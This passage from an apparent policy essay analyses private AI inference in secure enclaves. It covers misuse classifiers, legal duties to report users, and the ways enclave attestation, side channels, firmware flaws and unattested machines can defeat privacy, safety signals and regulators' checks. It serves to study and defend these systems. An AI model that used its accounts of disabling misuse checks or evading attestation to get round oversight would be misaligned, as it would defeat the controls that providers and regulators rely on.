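A provider should ask how many innocent customers it is willing to suspend to stop one attacker. In the same example, the classifier raised 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Suspending accounts on that evidence would make sense only if letting an attacker continue were more than about 105 times as harmful as wrongly suspending a customer. If a second private check left 90 correct alerts and 100 false ones, that threshold would fall to about 1.1 times.

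For most categories, then, a signal alone justifies asking for an explanation or temporarily blocking the one feature involved. Closing the account should require the results of a further private check, a pattern of alerts, or something in the provider's own records, such as a payment card it has already banned.

European law may require more when the customer is a person rather than a company. The GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When it allows such decisions, the person can usually request human review and contest the outcome. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score counts as such a decision if someone else relies heavily on the score.

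An employee who closes a freelance programmer's account after seeing only the label "cyberattack, severity 3" adds nothing to the classifier's judgement. A court could easily treat the closure as an automated decision if losing the account affected the programmer seriously enough. The reviewer would then need to see some content, either from the programmer or from an investigation inside the TEE.

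### Reporting a user to the authorities

It is unclear whether an unexamined alert gives a provider the actual knowledge that triggers the US duty to report child sexual abuse material. A report could lawfully contain little more than the account's name, but investigators would then have no image. With private inference, the provider might not have one to give them. OpenAI's exception for suspected images avoids this problem by giving up some privacy.

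The police would need a warrant to get further, and a judge would ask how reliable the alert was. American courts already face a similar question with drug-sniffing dogs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that an alert from a dog that had done well in training or certification can justify a search, but that the defendant may challenge the dog's record. Courts could treat a classifier with a tested detection rate the same way, but a judge told that 99 in 100 of its alerts are wrong should refuse the warrant. A defendant would also want to examine the classifier, which the provider wants to keep secret from attackers.

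The dog cases also bear on the expansion objection. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Court allowed a sniff without suspicion during a traffic stop because the dog revealed only drugs, which nobody has a right to possess. A government could use this comparison to defend requiring private scanning, but it holds only if the scanner detects nothing lawful, and a check for cyberattacks already flags lawful work by the hospital's security team.

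Threats of violence leave less time to act. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had to judge whether the conversations showed an imminent and credible risk, and an employee who had seen only "violence, severity 4" could not have made that judgement. Fixed questions would help here too. If the private check could report whether the user had named a place, a date and a weapon, the provider would have some basis for an emergency call to the police, though the police would still not have the user's words.

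### When the law forbids telling the user

Companies that report to the authorities often have to keep the report secret. American banks are forbidden to tell customers about suspicious activity reports filed on them. Under the Stored Communications Act, a court can forbid a provider to tell a customer about a warrant if, for example, the customer might destroy evidence. British technical capability notices are secret as well. A log that shows the user every disclosure, or an alert that goes straight to the customer, would conflict with such rules.

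How serious the conflict is depends on where the information is. If the provider already holds it, the provider can quietly obey a demand for it. If police demanded the hospital's identity records and past safety signals, the provider would hand them over without creating a new entry in CORDE's log, because the signals had already left the TEE.

If the police want text that exists only inside the TEE, the attested software would have to release it, and would first write a declaration that the hospital could read. The provider could instead persuade the court to accept the data it already has. It could stop serving that customer, which would hint at the demand. Or it could replace the software with a version that keeps no record, but every customer that checks would see the new measurement. British users could tell roughly what had happened when Apple withdrew encrypted backups in 2025, even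 though Apple could not discuss the order.

A provider ordered to widen the scan would need the customer's agreement to change the signed plan. A government could also order the hospital to sign and to keep the order secret. The hospital's lawyers would then know about the search, but its doctors and patients would not. Signed plans therefore protect an organisation from its provider better than they protect individuals from a government that can compel both the organisation and the provider.

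Designers could try to allow temporary secrecy by delaying some entries, but CORDE's numbering would reveal a hidden entry, because a user who sees numbers 14 and 16 knows that 15 exists. One solution would be to give every user a sealed entry each month, nearly always empty, that opens after a year. A disclosure under a court order would go into that month's entry, which would look like all the others until it opened. The provider could also publish how many sealed entries had contained disclosures, so that a sudden increase would reveal mass use.

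This would make the log compatible with a court order that lasts a few months, but not with the banks' rule, which has no end date. It would also let the software release text without the user knowing right away, and a government would certainly ask for longer delays.

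## Where the guarantees fail

A log entry, a safety signal and an attestation report are only as trustworthy as the machine that produces them. The hospital needs that machine to keep its letters private, the provider needs it to raise an alert about the impostor, and a regulator may need it to do both. They face different risks, because a provider that runs its own machines could breach the hospital's privacy but has no reason to sabotage its own alerts.

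### When the operator can touch the machine

Chip makers designed trusted execution environments (TEEs) mainly to keep out hostile software, such as a hijacked operating system, and assumed that nobody would tamper with the server itself. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that relies on such tampering and works against recent server chips from Intel and AMD. According to the researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, it also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the main processor's.

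According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes about three minutes and also requires control of the operating system. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs less than $1,000 and that the researchers had extracted secret attestation keys from some fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can sign a valid report for a machine that has no protection. The hospital's software would accept the report and encrypt the letter to that machine.

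Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason AMD plans no mitigation. AMD gave the same answer to a related attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. It does make exceptions, and in December 2025 it began releasing fixes for another flaw that requires physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these fixes as an extra layer of defence. The Hacker News reported no known use of TEE.fail by real attackers and expected countermeasures to be expensive.

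Leaving physical attacks out of the threat model makes sense for a company that rents a server from Amazon and trusts Amazon to secure the building. Private inference, however, is meant to protect data from the provider. A provider that runs its own data centre already has the access TEE.fail needs, because it controls the building, the server and the operating system. The hospital would have to trust the provider not to attack the machine.

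Attestation cannot settle this. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a report certifies that the chip is genuine but not where the machine is. The paper proposes adding evidence that the machine is in a place where such tampering is physically prevented. That would help if the hospital used Claude through Amazon's cloud, since Amazon has little reason to help Anthropic read customers' letters. It would help much less if the provider owned the building. The practical remedy is for a separate company to run the machines, though the provider would give up some control and some of its margin.

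Even so, attestation makes spying considerably harder. Under zero data retention (ZDR), one engineer could break the promise by switching on a log. To get around attestation with TEE.fail, a provider would have to send someone into its own data centre to modify a server, and everyone involved would have to keep quiet. Few companies would do that to read discharge letters, although a company under a secret government order might.

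### Leaks and bugs

Encryption hides what is in memory, but a program also leaks information through side channels, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses. The TDXRay attack recovered users' prompts from a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX while all of the machine's memory stayed encrypted. The leak came from the step that splits a prompt into tokens, or word fragments. *OTRO* (2026), a paper about defending against such attacks, reports over 90% similarity between the recovered and original text across several families of models.

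This is worse for the hospital than TEE.fail in one respect, because the provider needs only its ordinary control of the software around the TEE and never has to open the server.

AMD reviewed the research for its own chips and, in its *TDXRay* (2026), classes these side channels as known and out of scope. It advises software developers to write programs whose memory use does not depend on secret data. Fixing the leak therefore falls to whoever writes the program that runs the model, which in private inference is usually the provider.

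The crudest fix is to read the whole token table for every lookup, so the pattern of memory use never changes. With 100,000 entries, that means 100,000 reads instead of one. *OTRO* explores a scheme in which the work per lookup grows roughly with the square root of the table's size, which here is about 316, plus some regular reshuffling. Splitting text into tokens is a tiny share of the work of answering a prompt, so a provider could probably handle the extra computation. This would close only the leak from token lookups, though. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists side channels during text generation among six open problems for confidential computing.

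Ordinary programming errors are easier to fix. In 2025, Google's engineers reviewed the latest version of Intel's TDX with Intel's help. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw that let the server's operator take complete control of a protected machine and four that leaked confidential memory. Intel fixed all five before publication, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. But the new version added 34,862 lines of code, largely to let operators move running machines between servers, and each such feature can introduce more errors. The engineers also could not see the source code of a component that checks the platform's configuration, and they did not assess side channels that reveal patterns of memory use.

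AMD has had a similar run of repairs. In February 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed that a privileged attacker might be able to switch on a debugging interface inside the chip, a flaw it scored 8.7 out of 10 for severity. AMD writes the firmware fixes, the server's manufacturer packages them, and the operator installs them. The hospital's software must then refuse any machine without them. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the lowest version number that customers should accept for each family of chips. If the hospital's software still uses last year's minimum, an operator can leave the flaw unfixed and pass every check.

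On AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first to offer SEV-SNP, even the reported firmware version is unreliable. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the chips' root secret, which let them forge valid reports claiming any firmware version. The journaling app's check for old firmware would be useless on these chips.

Shen and Qin reported the attack to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied three weeks later that its expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on an earlier vulnerability that was already public. This is a poor answer, because AMD gave each firmware version its own signing key so that a hole in old firmware would not let anyone forge reports for new firmware. Part of the weakness is in code that AMD built permanently into the chip, so an update cannot remove it. The hospital can protect itself by refusing all Milan chips,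 but it would then lose any provider that still uses them. Shen and Qin did not show that later generations have the same flaw.

Outsiders know less about NVIDIA's protections. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) had to reconstruct how they work, because NVIDIA leaves many details undefined and keeps most of the components closed. The researchers reported their security findings to NVIDIA. Unlike the H100, the newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the GPU's own memory. But when Chrapek and colleagues wrote *Confidential LLM Inference* in 2025, no cloud company offered Blackwell's B100 with this protection enabled. By August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) could test eight B200s together, but it measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure, so there is much better evidence for the protection's speed than for its security.

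### Trusting the chip makers

All of this assumes that the chip makers are honest and keep their root keys safe, since a thief or a government with those keys could forge reports. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that an attacker could tamper with a maker's code or with the hardware on its way to the data centre. No maker is publicly known to have signed a false report, and a maker caught doing so would damage its own large business. But the hospital would see no sign of a successful forgery.

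A hospital could demand signatures from two makers, say AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU, but TEE.fail shows why this currently adds less protection than it seems to. If breaking the processor's attestation also breaks the GPU's, the hospital does not have two independent guarantees. The defence would work only if each chip's attestation stayed secure when the other's was broken. Preferably, the makers would also be in different countries, but AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all based in the United States.

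Gloria Z mentions another partial remedy, chips that derive their identity from tiny irregularities in the silicon. The maker would not have to install secret keys that it could copy. But it would still have to certify which chips are genuine, so it could certify a fake one.

### Settings, builds and updates

An uncompromised chip can still give a misleading report if the measurement leaves out important settings, as Trail of Bits stressed in its audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing. Gloria Z lists unmeasured feature flags, environment variables and command-line options among the gaps to look for. She thinks such gaps may be the most likely way for the whole scheme to fail, since an attacker who finds one does not need to break any cryptography.

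This problem is easier to fix than a hardware flaw, though the fix takes discipline. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference, sets its configuration file in advance and includes it in what the machine measures at startup. A small program runs first, enforces the file's settings, checks the GPUs' attestation and adds the results to the signed report. The drawback is that changing any setting changes the measurement, so the provider can no longer adjust a live service quietly.

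Customers also need to know what the measured software does. *OpenPcc* compared six earlier designs, including Apple's and Google's, and found that none let an outsider rebuild a complete working service from source and confirm its measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the assurance fails for everyone else if one party controls the build. Open code and reproducible builds would fix this, but they take engineering time and may expose the techniques that make a provider's service fast.

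A hospital that takes weeks to approve each update also keeps trusting old software with known flaws. An operator that wants to exploit a flaw can restart the old version, because the hospital's software still lists its measurement as acceptable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the same danger for keys, where retired software with a known flaw still has permission to decrypt. Each entry on the list therefore needs an expiry date, and the hospital needs someone to respond when an expired entry stops the service.

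### Sending one customer to the wrong machine

An attacker who has broken into one server out of a thousand gets very little unless the customer they are targeting connects to it. If a hospital sends 5,000 requests a day and its software picks servers at random, the compromised server receives about five of them. If the provider chooses the server instead, it can send all 5,000 to the compromised one.

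Apple limits this targeting by hiding who the user is from the system that assigns servers. That is harder with a business customer such as the hospital, which normally signs in with an account the provider has checked and billed. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks therefore make targeting easier, even though they reveal nothing about the letters. A provider could use relays and anonymous tokens to separate a customer's identity from its requests, but it would then lose the account information it uses to investigate misuse.

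Random choice also fails if the provider controls the list of servers. With one stolen attestation key, it could fill the list with a hundred fake servers that all use the same chip's identity. The hospital's software should therefore refuse any list that includes a chip more than once, and record the chips it has used so that an outside expert can look for odd patterns.

### What the provider can see anyway

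Private inference leaves the provider with metadata, meaning facts about a request other than its text, such as its length. If a prompt can have any length up to 16,384 characters, and all lengths are equally likely, its exact length gives the provider 14 bits of information, because 16,384 is 2^14. The safety signal in the earlier example gave the provider five bits.

The size and timing of encrypted answers can also leak information. Whisper Leak, which Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, tested 28 models and showed that someone watching the traffic could often tell whether a conversation was about a chosen sensitive topic. OpenAI, Mistral and Microsoft responded by adding filler of random length to answers. The paper considered eavesdroppers on the network, but a provider that runs private inference could watch the same traffic.

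Adding filler is an easy way to limit what a prompt's length reveals. If the hospital's software pads each prompt up to one of four sizes, the length reveals at most two bits. This adds about 2,000 characters to the average letter, and the TEE can strip them out before the model sees them. Hiding the length of an answer is more annoying for the doctor, because the software has to add filler and also hold the answer until a fixed time, which delays short answers.

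Billing records can undo these protections. Providers usually charge by the token, so an itemised bill reveals the lengths that the filler hid. If each ward has its own login, the bill also shows how many letters each ward wrote each night, and American investigators can get many such records with only a subpoena. To prevent this, the TEE could release only a monthly total, or the provider could sell requests in fixed sizes. Either choice would weaken the detection of resellers and copying campaigns, which depends on volume and timing.

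### Machines outside the check

Unlike the hospital, a regulator also has to account for machines that send no report, and even a small share of a provider's machines can handle many requests. The provider in the earlier example handles 10 million requests a day, so 1% of its capacity could answer 100,000 a day without any check. Gloria Z gives a similar calculation for training. If a data centre secretly diverted 1% of its 10,000 GPUs, and each did 10^15 operations a second, the diverted GPUs would take a little over 100 days to reach 10^24 operations, the stricter threshold in one proposed treaty.

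She suggests comparing what a company declares with its electricity use and network traffic, rerunning randomly chosen work, and challenging GPUs to prove that they hold the declared model in memory. These methods make cheating harder because the company would have to falsify several records consistently. But some of them weaken privacy. Counters inside a chip could show how much work it has done, but researchers have used such counters to extract secrets from AMD's protected machines. A regulator that demanded access to the counters would create a side channel that could leak the hospital's letters.

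The hospital is safe only if the check covers every machine that handles its letter. The Blackwell study tested a single server with eight GPUs, which together have roughly 1.5 terabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters fits in that memory, but one with two trillion does not. Large services also often use one group of machines to read the prompt and another to write the answer, and pass a processed form of the text between them. The study describes protecting such transfers between servers as structurally harder and did not measure the overhead. A report from the first machine covers the others only if that machine checks them before sending anything.

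### Whom each failure hurts

The table weighs each failure for a provider that runs its own machines, unless it says otherwise.

| What fails | Hospital's privacy | Provider's trust in its signals | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tampers with the server | Serious | Minor, unless customers or resellers run the machines | Serious |
| Memory use reveals nothing | Serious, and hard to detect | Minor | Minor |
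| Chip makers' keys are safe | Serious if a government is the threat | Minor | Serious, especially abroad |
| The measurement covers all settings | Serious, and perhaps the likeliest failure | Minor, since the provider chooses the settings | Serious, since the company could switch off the check |
| Metadata reveals little | Moderate | Helps the provider detect misuse | Helps detect undeclared use |
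| Every machine is attested | Minor, if the software checks every machine used | Minor | Serious |

The provider's risk depends mostly on who runs the hardware. An impostor who only sends requests over the internet cannot tamper with the server and has to fool the classifier instead. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe installing a protected model on the customer's own premises, where an impostor would have unlimited time alone with the machine. Breaking its protections could disable the misuse check and might expose the model's weights, which the impostor could then run without the provider. A company should therefore not rely on a TEE alone when it installs its strongest model on a customer's premises.

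A regulator is in the worst position, because it has to assume that the company that owns the machines might cheat. If it accepts the company's count of safety signals as evidence of how much misuse occurs, it needs the check to run everywhere and the company to be unable to suppress an alert. If it also promises citizens that nobody reads their prompts, it needs the privacy guarantee to hold against that same company. Ansari rated 20 ways to govern AI in use and reached a similar result. Companies already have the basic technology for 15 of them in production, but he rated none adequate when a highly capable state runs the model. Regulators do have tools that the hospital lacks, such as inspections, fines and employees willing to report their employers.

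### Running a model alone

All these failures concern people who use a provider. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer has no account, sends no requests to a provider and triggers no signal. Ansari notes that fine-tuning (further training) can also remove the refusals a developer built into a model, while checks on an outside platform can remain in place. Those checks don't apply to an impostor who runs the model alone, without an outside platform.

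How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the gap at about a year in 2024 and at about three months on average in October 2025. The two estimates used different measures, so they are not reliable evidence that the gap narrowed. Both are more than a year old, and the gap may be different for cyberattacks than for general ability, but three months is still the best available starting point.

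Because open models can catch up with closed ones, KYC for a new model mostly buys time. Suppose a closed model learns to find weaknesses in remote-access software, and an open model can do the same 90 days later. If the software's maker needs 30 days to write a fix and a hospital then needs 45 to install it, the hospital is protected 15 days before an attacker can use the open model. If open models trail by only one month, the hospital is exposed for 45 days. In both cases, the usefulness of the identity check depends on defenders getting the closed model early and using it, which is the reasoning behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's vetted programmes for security work.

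Once an open model has caught up with an older model, checks on that model do little against a skilled attacker, but the provider still keeps the passport scan and the hospital still bears the burden of the checks. If the checks were meant only to delay attackers, it would be reasonable to let them lapse at that point.

Running a large open model takes expensive hardware, which an attacker may have to rent from a cloud company. That company can ask for identification, as Egan and Heim proposed, but it sees the rented machine rather than the prompts. Many people who misuse chatbots are not looking for the least supervised model, so a check that stops banned users from returning, as the Tumbler Ridge killer did, stays useful however good open models become.
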